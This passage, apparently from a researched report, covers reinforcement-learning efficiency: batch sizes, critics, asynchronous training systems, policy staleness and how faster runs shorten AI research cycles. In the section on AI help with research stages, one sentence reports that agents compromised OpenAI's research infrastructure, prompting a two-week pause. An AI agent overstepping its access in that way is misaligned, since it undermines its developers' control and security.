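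With eight times as many questions per update, the run needed an eighth as many updates but took only 29% less time, because each update took 34 minutes instead of six. The time saved came from generating text more efficiently, since a GPU reads the model's parameters from memory to produce the next token, and one reading can be used for many solutions at once. The learning rate also mattered a great deal. When the team doubled the batch from 128 to 256 without changing the learning rate, the run needed 67% more solutions and took 16.9 hours.

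The Tencent runs made one update per batch of new solutions. Many teams split each batch and make several updates, which lowers the limit. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) made eight updates per batch on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the same square-root rule. As they raised the learning rate tenfold, the critical batch size fell from about 9,000 solutions to 2,000, well below the noise scale. Under the square-root rule, training with larger batches takes fewer but longer steps, which overshoot more when the learning rate is already high. A run that began with 512 solutions per batch and later switched to 4,096 or 8,192 learned almost as well as one with the best fixed batch size.

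The best batch size can also depend on how long a team plans to train. Wei and colleagues cite ScaleRL, a study of language-model training in which runs with larger batches improved more slowly at first but ended with higher scores.

### Reducing noise without a larger batch

Averaging is the simplest way to reduce noise, but a critic can also reduce some of it, because its predictions help the algorithm identify which actions did better than expected. Wei and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks, with and without a critic. With the critic, 128 rollouts per update gave the same test score as 512 without it, and training took an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 rollouts per update, the critic no longer helped, and training without it used 18–29% less compute. They ran each setting only once, but the pattern matched their more extensive tests on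 mathematics and control tasks.

Off-policy methods reuse stored steps, so a larger batch, such as FastSAC's, requires more computation for learning but no extra simulation. The noise scale is also a poor guide to choosing a batch size for these methods. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found that it correlated little with the best batch size for one family of them.

### Eight thousand environments and a safety limit

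On-policy methods usually enlarge their batches by adding environments and taking fewer steps from each. Rudin and colleagues found that such short stretches harmed learning. They also cause a problem when the policy must obey a limit that applies to a whole episode.

In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, Lim and Yoo (2026) studied this problem with two simulated agents, a simple point robot and a car, which had to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazard zones. Each time step in a hazard zone added one penalty point, and the average penalty could not exceed 25 points per episode of 1,000 steps. They ran 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 environments and made 500 updates, one after every ten steps.

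If all the environments start together, their episodes also end together, only once every hundred updates, so each episode's safety cost reflects a hundred different policies, most of them out of date. With 2,000 environments and an established algorithm for safe training, the average cost reached 55 points for the point robot and 66 for the car, more than twice the limit.

Lim and Yoo therefore started the environments in a hundred groups, spaced ten steps apart. Every batch then covered all parts of an episode, and the sum of the groups' average costs gave an up-to-date estimate for the whole episode. This lowered the costs to 27 and 29. They also added a safety margin for the estimate's uncertainty. This lowered both costs to about 14, but the agents became overcautious and collected much less reward.

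With 8,000 environments, the estimate was more precise, so the margin could shrink. The point robot's reward rose from 7.6 to 18.8 and the car's from 18.5 to 29.6. Both agents' costs rose from about 14 to about 21, still under the limit of 25. An alternative estimate, based on a critic's predictions, still exceeded the limit in several settings. The limit applies to the average cost, so individual episodes can exceed it.

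Lim and Yoo found that 8,000 environments gave similar rewards and better control of costs in substantially less time than the usual set-up of a few environments and full-length episodes. They show the time saved as learning curves and do not give a single speedup figure. For the same number of samples, however, the massively parallel runs generally earned less reward. Going from 2,000 to 8,000 environments quadrupled the samples and made the 500 updates take 3.2 times as long for the point robot and 3.9 times as long for the car.

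### A faster run can be a more expensive one

Suppose that in the invented run with a critical batch size of 1,000, one GPU processes a batch of 1,000 in a second, and ten GPUs together process a batch of 10,000 in a second. With the smaller batch, the run takes 5.6 hours and uses 5.6 GPU-hours. With the larger batch, it takes 3.1 hours and uses 31 GPU-hours.

A team with ten GPUs and ten ideas could run all ten experiments at once with the smaller batch and have every result after 5.6 hours. If it used the larger batch and ran the experiments one at a time on all ten GPUs, it would have the first result after 3.1 hours and the last after 31. The larger batch helps only if the team needs one result before it can choose the next experiment.

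A gain in compute efficiency reduces the GPU-hours needed for the same result. The critic cut them from 342 to 91, and Tencent's larger batches, up to 1,024 questions, also reduced them by making better use of the same GPUs. Both changes leave compute free for other experiments. Moving from 1,000 to 10,000 samples per batch leaves less, because the compute needed for the same score rises 5.5-fold. Counting that move as algorithmic progress would treat a loss of compute efficiency as a gain.

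## Keeping many GPUs busy when language models learn by reinforcement

A GPU runs efficiently while a language model writes a large batch of answers, but not once the short answers finish and only a few long ones remain. Much of the engineering behind faster runs therefore aims to keep GPUs busy within and between batches. The resulting systems make training roughly twice as fast, sometimes more, but the model has to learn from answers written by a slightly earlier version of itself.

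### Two jobs that take turns

Each round of training has two stages. In *generation*, the policy writes answers one token at a time, and its speed is limited by how fast the GPU can read the model's parameters from memory. In the *update*, the answers are already complete, so the GPU can process many of their tokens at once, and the speed is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. Generation usually takes 50–80% of a round, according to *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training system from the Chinese company Meituan.

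In the simplest arrangement, called *synchronous* training, all the GPUs generate answers with the policy, and then all of them update it. The update cannot start until the policy has finished its longest answer.

Suppose ten GPUs generate 100 answers, with each GPU working on ten at once. Ninety-nine answers take one minute each, and the last takes ten minutes. The update then takes one minute on all ten GPUs, so the round lasts 11 minutes. After the first minute, nine GPUs are idle until the update, and the tenth is working on a single answer. The GPUs could have done 100 × 10 = 1,000 answer-minutes of writing in those ten minutes, but the answers took only 99 × 1 + 1 × 10 = 109, so about 89% of the capacity went unused. Adding GPUs would not shorten the writing phase, because the long answer's tokens still have to be generated one after another.

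Real batches can be just as uneven. Hu, Liu and colleagues calculated the wasted share of generation time as

(longest answer − average answer) / longest answer

In synchronous training on math problems, this share rose from about 75% after 20 steps to 88.5% after 100. At that point, the longest solution had 30,720 tokens and the average one had 3,536.

Dropping the slowest solutions would shorten each round but also remove many useful ones. Hu, Liu and colleagues scored 16 solutions to each question as +1 or −1 and measured the variance of the scores, since the model learns nothing from a question when all its solutions score the same. The variance was about 1.0 for questions with 8 to 11 correct solutions and 0.25 for those with 15 or 16, and the solutions in the first group were about a quarter longer. Length is only a rough guide to usefulness, though, because questions with one to three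 correct solutions had the longest solutions but a variance of only 0.41.

### Separate GPUs and a queue

One remedy starts by giving generation and updates separate pools of GPUs. The two jobs work best with different ways of dividing a large model among chips, and separate pools let a team choose the best set-up for each. But if the pools still take turns, each one sits idle while the other works.

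The next step is to overlap the jobs, so that one pool of GPUs generates a batch while the other trains on the previous one. In the example, with five GPUs in each pool, this would shorten a round from 11 minutes to ten at best, because a batch isn't complete until its longest answer is finished.

The big gain comes from not waiting for a particular batch to finish. The generators start a new answer whenever they finish one and put finished answers in a queue, from which the trainer takes the first 100. Five GPUs writing 50 answers at once produce 100 every 2.2 minutes on average. Meanwhile, the trainer needs two minutes per update because it has half the GPUs. A round now takes about 2.2 minutes instead of 11. The slow answer still takes ten minutes, but it occupies only one of the 50 places.

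This is called *asynchronous* training. Its best-known predecessor is IMPALA, which Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues published in 2018, before the current language models. IMPALA separated the programs that gather experience from the one that learns, and corrected for the experience being out of date.

The generation and training pools have to be the right size. If generation is too slow, the trainer waits, and if it is too fast, answers pile up. The best split also shifts during training, for example as the policy learns to write longer answers. *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that poorly matched pools could leave GPUs idle for up to 60% of each round. Moving GPUs from one job to the other normally means restarting the software, which took about four to six minutes in the paper's tests. ReFlow prepares every GPU for both jobs in advance, and on 32 GPUs it changed the split in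 six to nine seconds.

ReFlow also lets the trainer reuse answers when there are not enough new ones. Reused answers can make up at most half of a batch, and each counts half as much as a new one. These limits matter because simply reusing a fixed share of the previous batch slowed learning and made the final model worse.

Another approach is to even out the work before generation starts. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues, 2026) describes ASP, a system developed at the Chinese company Huawei and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. ASP uses a small language model to predict the length of each answer, then groups questions with similar predictions so that answers on the same GPU finish at about the same time. It mixes short and long groups to keep the supply of answers steady, because running the groups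 from shortest to longest would give the trainer too many answers at first and too few later.

### New weights in mid-answer, or several policies at once

In the example, the trainer makes four or five updates while the generators write the ten-minute answer. Designers have to decide what happens to a half-written answer when a new version of the policy arrives.

PipelineRL, a system from the American software company ServiceNow, can switch to a new version of the model partway through an answer. After every update, the generators pause briefly, receive the new parameters (or *weights*) and continue from the next token. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) call these "in-flight weight updates" in *PipelineRL*. A long answer may therefore begin with a policy many updates old and end with a recent one. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the ScaleRL study,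 found that this approach also led to higher final scores than alternating between generating answers and training.

Switching to new weights in mid-answer creates two problems. While it writes, a language model stores intermediate results for the text so far, called the *KV cache*, so that it does not have to process all of it again for every token. These results depend on the weights, so some systems recompute them after each switch. Hu, Liu and colleagues point out that this takes more and more time as answers get longer. The answer is also a mixture that no single policy would have produced, which complicates the theory behind the update.

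DORA avoids both problems by running several versions of the policy at once. The version that starts an answer also finishes it, while other GPUs start new answers with the latest version. As an old version runs out of answers to finish, DORA gathers the remaining ones on fewer GPUs and gives the freed GPUs to the latest version. It moves the half-written answers with their KV caches, so the GPUs that receive them can continue almost immediately.

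DORA sets a fixed limit on the number of policy versions in use and retires the oldest only after the trainer has received all its answers. This limits how outdated any answer can be. A low limit keeps the data fresh but can bring back some of the waiting. Hu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that switching versions mid-answer can keep long answers closer to the current policy, since DORA uses the same version for the whole answer.

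### Learning from outdated answers

The *staleness* or *policy lag* of a token is the number of updates between the version of the policy that generated it and the version being trained on it. Asynchronous training raises throughput, but as Piché and colleagues note, the policy learns less from each answer if the answers are too stale. The run may then take longer even though the GPUs are busier.

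The usual correction is an *importance weight*, which compares how likely the current policy and the old one are to choose the same token:

w = (current policy's probability) / (old policy's probability)

If the old policy gave a token a probability of 20% and the current policy gives it 40%, the token gets a weight of 2. If the current policy gives it only 5%, the weight is 0.25. This makes the old answers count roughly as they would if the current policy had written them. But a token that was very unlikely under the old policy can get a huge weight and dominate the update, so PipelineRL caps the weights at 5.

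*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent ten days reproducing a published experiment on importance weights as a correction for old answers. With two sizes of model, training without the weights collapsed once the answers were too old, while training with them remained stable. However, answers can still become too old for the weights to correct. Piché and colleagues found that training with the correction was stable when they generated enough answers for 32 updates at a time, but failed when they generated enough for 64.

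Smaller lags can slow learning without causing a collapse. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), Li, Ling and colleagues at the Chinese company ByteDance trained an 8-billion-parameter model with different limits on lag. Higher limits made early learning slower, most clearly at a limit of eight updates.

They also separated staleness into what builds up while the generators write an answer and what builds up while the answer waits in the queue. The first is hard to avoid with long answers, but the second often serves no purpose. When generation outpaces training, each update makes every waiting answer one version older, and the backlog doesn't speed up training because the trainer is already fully busy.

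Their method, PACE, therefore throws some finished answers away. The share it aims to discard is

(answers waiting − target number) / answers waiting

When 400 answers are waiting and the target is 300, PACE discards a quarter of them. Discarding the oldest would mostly remove long solutions to hard problems, so PACE also checks how much the policy's probabilities for each answer's text have changed since it was generated. If they have changed little, the time spent writing the answer counts less in deciding whether to discard it. After the same training time, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 18.7% higher than in asynchronous training without this filter.

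Systems also differ in how they handle answers that exceed the limit. *Miles v0.1* (2026), from the developer RadixArk, describes a system that drops all the attempts at a question if the oldest token in any of them is too old. The system in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) ignores only the tokens that are too old and learns from the rest, so it can still use part of a long, compute-intensive rollout.

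Answers from older versions of a model can also look worse than they are. In DORA, answers from the current version were correct 58.9% of the time and those from the previous version 55.6%. Harder questions take longer to answer, so their answers more often come from an older version. When Hu, Liu and colleagues compared questions of similar difficulty, the difference almost vanished. The older answers were therefore about as good as the new ones, but this doesn't show that the model learned equally well from them. In a separate test, DORA learned somewhat more slowly with a staleness limit of three than with a limit of one.

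### How much time these systems save

A fair comparison measures how long two systems take to train equally good models. Many papers instead measure throughput over a few steps and check separately that the reward still rises. The main results are:

| System | Reported gain | Evidence that learning did not suffer |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 47.1% less GPU time than synchronous training | Same accuracy on mathematics benchmarks |
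| PipelineRL | About twice as fast as alternating between the jobs | Same reward during training |
| MOLT | 12,000 updates in 68.55 hours instead of 164.77 | Nearly equal benchmark accuracy after 6,000 updates |
| ReFlow | 1.07 to 2.06 times the throughput of other systems | Similar reward during training, reached sooner |
| DORA | Up to 2.12 times the throughput of synchronous training | Similar reward over 100 steps in a separate test |
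| ASP | Up to 3.22 times the throughput of a synchronous system | Similar reward over 30 updates in a separate test |

The results for PACE and PipelineRL come closest to a fair comparison because they measure the resources needed to reach the same score. PipelineRL's result is less certain than it looks, though. Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, but they estimated the conventional method's speed from a smaller set-up rather than running it at full scale. They also measured success by reward on the training problems, not accuracy on new ones.

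The longest comparison is in *MOLT* (2026), where Hu, Li and colleagues used NVIDIA's training system of the same name to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 16 GPUs, once synchronously and once asynchronously. After 6,000 updates, accuracy averaged 48.91% with synchronous training and 48.80% with asynchronous. They give no such comparison for the full 12,000 updates, so the evidence for equal quality covers only the first half of the run. Asynchronous training was 2.4 times as fast, so the 12,000 updates took about 1,100 GPU-hours instead of 2,640. Unlike a very large batch, asynchronous training can therefore save both time and compute.

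DORA's reported gains vary widely depending on what is measured and which system it is compared with. On 64 GPUs, the part of each step spent only on generating answers, without simultaneous training, fell from 14.9 minutes to 1.8. This is the 8.2-fold speedup of the "rollout stage" in the paper's summary, but the whole step became only 1.56 times as fast. The figures imply that the rest of the step grew from about 8 minutes to 13, probably because DORA reserves some of the GPUs for generation. The 2.12-fold gain in throughput comes from a test on 128 GPUs. In that test, DORA's throughput was only 11% higher than that of a system that switches policies in mid-answer, so most of the benefit came from eliminating the wait for long answers, which both systems do.

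Tian and colleagues measure ReFlow's throughput by counting all the tokens that the trainer processes, including those in reused answers. A batch with many reused answers therefore raises throughput even if the model learns less from it. Their plots of reward against time are better evidence, and they also show ReFlow reaching similar rewards sooner.

ASP's 3.22-fold gain comes from comparing two complete systems that differ in many ways. When Chikhi and colleagues added only their scheduler to an otherwise identical system, the average time per update fell by 10.9%, from 238 to 212 seconds. They also report that Huawei used ASP to train a model for the telecommunications industry, and that the training period fell from more than three months to two. This was not a controlled experiment, so other changes may have contributed. The period also shrank by much less than a threefold gain in throughput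 would suggest, possibly because months of training include evaluations, repairs and changes to the data, which a faster pipeline does not shorten.

These systems support the premise that efficiency gains shorten runs, but the gains are far smaller than those in simulated robotics. There, a GPU simulator greatly reduced the compute needed for each step of experience. Asynchronous training mostly removes idle time. The policy still has to generate every answer, so the gains run out once the GPUs are busy nearly all the time.

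### Agents that wait for tools

The waiting problem gets worse when language models work as *agents*, which take many actions in a row and use tools such as a web browser or a command line. One rollout may finish in seconds while another waits minutes for a program to run. More or faster GPUs do not shorten that wait. Predicting answer length also helps less because, as Tian and colleagues note, tool use can take more time than generating text.

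When Meituan trained a model with about 500 billion parameters on 4,096 chips, DORA generated rollouts 3.6 times as fast as the company's synchronous system for mathematics and reasoning with tools. It was up to 6.2 times as fast for agent tasks, where the rollouts were longest and most uneven.

RadixArk used Miles to train GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, to solve programming tasks at a command line. Half of the 64 GPUs generated rollouts and the other half trained the model. A rollout could last up to 30 turns or one hour, and each update used 64 rollouts. The median update took 263 seconds over the first 30 measured steps. In synchronous training, each update waits for all 64 rollouts to finish, so a single one-hour rollout would have made that round last at least an hour. Miles allowed up to 128 rollouts at once. Typically 90 to 100 were generating text, and many of the others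 were waiting for tools. RadixArk did not run a synchronous version, so the time saved is unknown.

Algorithms that compare several attempts at the same task add another wait. Miles made eight attempts at each task and could not use any until all eight had finished. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) makes only one attempt per task and compares its reward with those for other tasks, so the trainer can use each rollout immediately. This makes stable learning harder, because a low reward may only mean that the task was hard. But Hu, Li and colleagues used the method to train a 30-billion-parameter agent with a Python tool, at a lag of about eight updates. Over 1,464 updates, the agent's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 46% to 66%.

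Much longer rollouts would increase the lag well beyond that. At the pace of the GLM-5.2 run, the trainer would make nearly 70 updates during a five-hour task. If the system ignored tokens more than eight updates old, the agent would learn from only about the last 35 minutes of its work. A system that drops whole rollouts for containing old tokens would discard all five hours.

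## From a faster run to a shorter research cycle

A GPU simulator can cut a robot's training from hours to minutes, and an asynchronous pipeline can roughly halve a language model's training time. How much this shortens the research cycle depends on how much of the cycle researchers spent waiting for runs, and on whether they keep their experiments the same size or use the speedup to make them larger.

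### What a cycle consists of

In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tried to list everything that people at AI companies do to develop a model. It sorted more than sixty tasks into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. During a run, somebody has to watch it, catch problems early and restart it after a failure.

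Five stages matter most in a single experiment. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new reward makes a language model better at using a web browser. During *design*, the researcher decides which versions to compare and on which tasks. *Coding* means writing the reward and fixing errors in it. The job is then *queueing* until the company's shared cluster has enough free GPUs. When the job has finished *running*, the researcher begins the *analysis*, which involves reading rollouts, comparing scores and deciding whether the difference is real.

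How long a job waits in the queue depends on how runs became faster. A job with five eight-hour jobs ahead of it waits 40 hours. If a better method cuts the GPU-hours of every job tenfold, the wait falls to four hours. If each team instead shortens its run by using ten times as many GPUs, the cluster has just as much work to do, and a job may wait longer for that many GPUs to be free at once.

A company's GPUs can sit idle even while its researchers wait for them. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less fully than final training runs do, because of gaps between runs, failed jobs and debugging.

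### How far a faster run shortens the cycle

Amdahl's law, which limits the benefit of a faster simulator, also applies to the research cycle. If running takes up a share p of the cycle and becomes s times as fast, the whole cycle speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Making runs ten times as fast would make the whole research cycle 3.1 times as fast if runs had taken up 75% of it, but only 1.4 times as fast if they had taken up 30%. In the second case, even runs that finished instantly would barely shorten the cycle further.

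The result changes if AI also speeds up the other stages. Take a ten-day cycle with three days of running, and suppose that AI makes everything else five times as fast:

| | Other stages | Running | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7 days | 3 days | 10 days |
| Runs ten times as fast | 7 days | 0.3 days | 7.3 days |
| Other stages five times as fast | 1.4 days | 3 days | 4.4 days |
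| Both | 1.4 days | 0.3 days | 1.7 days |

Automating coding and analysis makes faster runs more valuable. Faster runs save 2.7 days with or without AI help, but AI help shortens the cycle they save it from, from ten days to 4.4. This raises the share of time spent running from 0.3 to 0.68, so the same improvement in run speed makes the cycle 2.6 times as fast instead of 1.4 times.

The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the stages happen one after another and that every cycle needs the same amount of each. A run that finishes overnight takes up none of the researcher's working day, so cutting it from eight hours to four may change nothing. If it takes only ten minutes, the researcher can try several versions the same day.

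### How much of the time goes to experiments

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how long AI agents take to do research. It gave 13 computer-science topics to three agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot's Kimi Code. Each agent wrote three papers per topic, for a total of 117. For each paper, the agent came up with an idea, ran the experiments on a single GPU or a few CPU cores, and wrote and revised the text. On average, a paper took Claude Code 13.0 hours, Codex 6.8 and Kimi Code 4.1. The experiment stage took 67–83% of that time.

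If this stage consisted entirely of running time, runs ten times as fast would make the whole process 2.5 to 4 times as fast. The real gain would be smaller, because the agents also planned their experiments and wrote and corrected code during this stage. Running time is probably an even smaller share of the process for human researchers, since agents write code and text much faster than people and work through the night.

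Huawei's telecommunications model provides a rough estimate of how much time training runs take up in a project carried out by people. Its training period fell by about a third with a new training system, which made runs up to 3.22 times as fast in tests. If the project's runs sped up by that much and nothing else changed, they took up about half of the original period, but either assumption could be wrong.

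Zhang and colleagues also tested whether more computing power would improve the papers. They had Codex repeat its work on the eight topics that needed a GPU, on the same budget but with eight H100s instead of one A6000, an older and slower chip. The average review score fell from 4.50 to 4.26 out of 10. Scores fell on four topics, rose slightly on three and stayed the same on one. With three papers per topic and AI models as reviewers, the drop may be due to chance, but there was no sign of improvement.

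Even when experiments take up most of the time, computing power may not be what limits the quality of the papers. Faster chips shorten an agent's experiments, but the agent still has to choose good ones. Codex planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, and 41% of its original papers rested on too little evidence, such as one small dataset or a single run of a method whose results vary by chance. In one case, it tested an idea about image recognition using one model and one standard dataset of tiny images, and faster chips would have produced the same weak evidence sooner.

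Codex could have used the extra capacity for more datasets and repeated runs, but the scores suggest that the capacity helped little. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents' ability to design experiments is the limiting factor. Their result is therefore evidence against the premise that shorter cycles yield more sound findings, but it provides little evidence on whether faster runs shorten cycles. The agents used models from early 2026, and stronger models may make better use of the same hardware.

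### AI help with the other stages

AI is already speeding up the work around the runs at the leading companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025. By May, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of that code. Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

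Debugging has become faster as well. In one case, a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause in about two hours by testing one setting at a time, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers now post fewer questions in a main channel for technical help. One team stopped holding office hours for people with failing experiments because so few came. This shortens the research cycle because researchers spend less time waiting for a colleague who knows the answer.

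AI can also make the run faster. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs would speed up far less.

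Design is harder to automate. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in which one of its researchers took an unproductive detour while working with Claude. It showed models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

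These moments favour the models, because Anthropic picked cases in which the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. The test therefore shows that newer models are better at avoiding some human mistakes, but it doesn't show that they have better judgement than researchers overall.

People still take part in most of the work. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic later estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

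As coding gets faster, other stages take up a larger share of the cycle. At Anthropic, human review of code has become a bottleneck, and employees now produce more ideas and tools than the company can follow up on. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. Safety problems can also stop runs. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tightened its controls, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

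### What eight times the code means for a researcher

Staff surveys are one way to estimate how much faster people work overall. When Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had judged an earlier Anthropic survey weak evidence because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. People can also misjudge their own speed, as in an early 2025 METR trial where open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

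In July 2026 Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out the answer from the amount of code instead. Kwa used a standard formula from economics:

research output = (amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa set it at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people told him seemed reasonable. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

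This formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is zero, every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law. Someone who spent half their time coding could at most double their output and the amount of code they write, however fast coding became. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code is incompatible with this limit, unless much of the new code is padding. Researchers must now be using more code for each piece of research.

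Kwa then tried other elasticities and calculated what each would imply:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup of coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The estimate hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers move their time to other tasks as coding gets faster, so only an enormous coding speedup could explain eight times as much code. If it substitutes well, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speedup could explain the increase.

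Anthropic's eightfold rise is the weakest part of the calculation. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and when Kwa allowed for this, the estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's trial, developers added perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the true factor could have been anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. A factor of 1.8 would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4 and Kwa's estimate to about two. Researchers may also write code they would not have bothered to write by hand, because it is now easy or fun. Kwa's best guess was that AI coding agents made researchers at Anthropic about 2.5 times as productive.

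Others at METR disagreed. Nate Rush found a doubling plausible but thought Kwa had put too much weight on a single measure. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's staff write only about 2.5 times as much real code. In Kwa's basic formula, that would raise research output by a factor of just 1.6. Anthropic could settle part of this dispute by measuring how much of its new code people use and how its staff divide their time.

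Research also needs compute, so the overall pace rises less than researchers' productivity. Kwa estimates that making researchers 2.8 times as productive would speed up research and development as a whole by a factor of about 1.8. He thinks researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about five times. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

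The invented example above, in which AI made all other stages five times as fast, therefore assumes a larger speedup than these estimates support. If those stages were 2.5 times as fast, which is Kwa's best guess, the share of the cycle spent running would rise from 0.3 to 0.52. Runs ten times as fast would then make the cycle 1.9 times as fast, still more than the 1.4 times without AI help.

### When every cycle needs a real robot

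In robotics, a research cycle may also include a test on hardware, which a faster GPU cannot shorten. The robot walks in real time, its batteries run down, and someone has to set it up and repair it after a fall.

Suppose a team tries ten versions of a reward for a walking humanoid. Training used to take three hours per version and now takes 15 minutes, the time Seo and colleagues needed with FastSAC. Adjusting the reward takes half an hour each time, and a hardware test takes four hours:

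| | With three-hour training | With 15-minute training | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all ten versions on the robot | 75 hours | 47.5 hours | 1.6 times |
| Test only the final version on the robot | 39 hours | 11.5 hours | 3.4 times |

Training is twelve times as fast in both rows, but the team gains much more from the speedup if the simulator can replace most of the hardware tests. The simulator can often replace tests for visible faults, such as a dragging leg, but not tests for anything the simulation leaves out or gets wrong, such as how a foot sinks into soft ground.

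Quick training also makes each test more useful. After a failed test, a team that needs three hours to train a new policy will probably pack up for the day. If training takes 15 minutes, the team can change the reward and try again while the robot is still set up, so it can test several versions without repeating the preparation.

### When savings go into larger runs

These calculations apply only if the experiment stays the same size. If a team enlarges it on the same hardware, s in the formula becomes the efficiency gain divided by the growth in the run's compute. If the new experiment needs four times as much compute, a tenfold efficiency gain makes the run only 2.5 times as fast. With runs taking up 30% of the cycle, the whole cycle becomes about 1.2 times as fast. If the experiment needs ten times as much compute, the cycle does not get shorter.

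The largest reinforcement-learning runs have grown very quickly. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it said it had used more than ten times as much training compute as for the previous model, o1. Reflection's run for Beam used about 7 million GPU-hours, roughly 70 times as many as DeepSeek's run for R1-Zero, and took more than three times as long, despite asynchronous training.

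Epoch AI estimates that the duration of training runs for the most advanced language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 per year since 2020, even as chips and algorithms improved. Developers have used these improvements, and a lot of additional hardware, to train better models instead of finishing sooner. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense, and expects the longest ones to reach that limit around 2027.

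Spending on compute has also risen. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes this as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use and people use so much more of it that total spending rises.

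It is harder to tell how much of this money pays for experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that 90% of it did not go to final runs, but that 90% paid for more than experiments. The split may have changed since, because companies have expanded reinforcement learning. Still, if final runs use a small part of research compute, their increased length is weak evidence of how long an ordinary experiment takes.

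OpenAI's records suggest that some of the growth has gone into running more experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter rose during 2026 and in August reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute also grew a lot over this period, so faster methods and AI help cannot explain the whole increase. It does not give the size or duration of the experiments. A researcher who runs twice as many experiments at once may wait just as long for each result.

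On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems. Over the following week, the GPU capacity assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the capacity for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. A security restriction freed these GPUs, but the case suggests that compute saved by a more efficient method would also go to other projects within days.

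Coding agents also need compute. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI output per day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that researchers' use at OpenAI had recently been doubling about every month. If this continues, the agents that shorten coding and analysis will compete with experiments for the same chips, and jobs may wait longer to run.

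A team that can train on ten times as many rollouts in a week may get a better model, or learn whether an idea works at a scale closer to that of a final run. But it still has to wait a week for the result. If each experiment depends on the previous one, the team can complete at most 52 in a year, however large they are, and it gets no more chances to correct its mistakes than before.

An efficiency gain can go toward a shorter research cycle, larger training runs, or some of each. With a tenfold gain, a run can finish in a tenth of the time, be ten times as large and take the same time, or be four times as large and finish 2.5 times as fast. Applying the full factor of ten to both research speed and run size counts the gain twice.

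## Experiments in sequence and experiments in parallel

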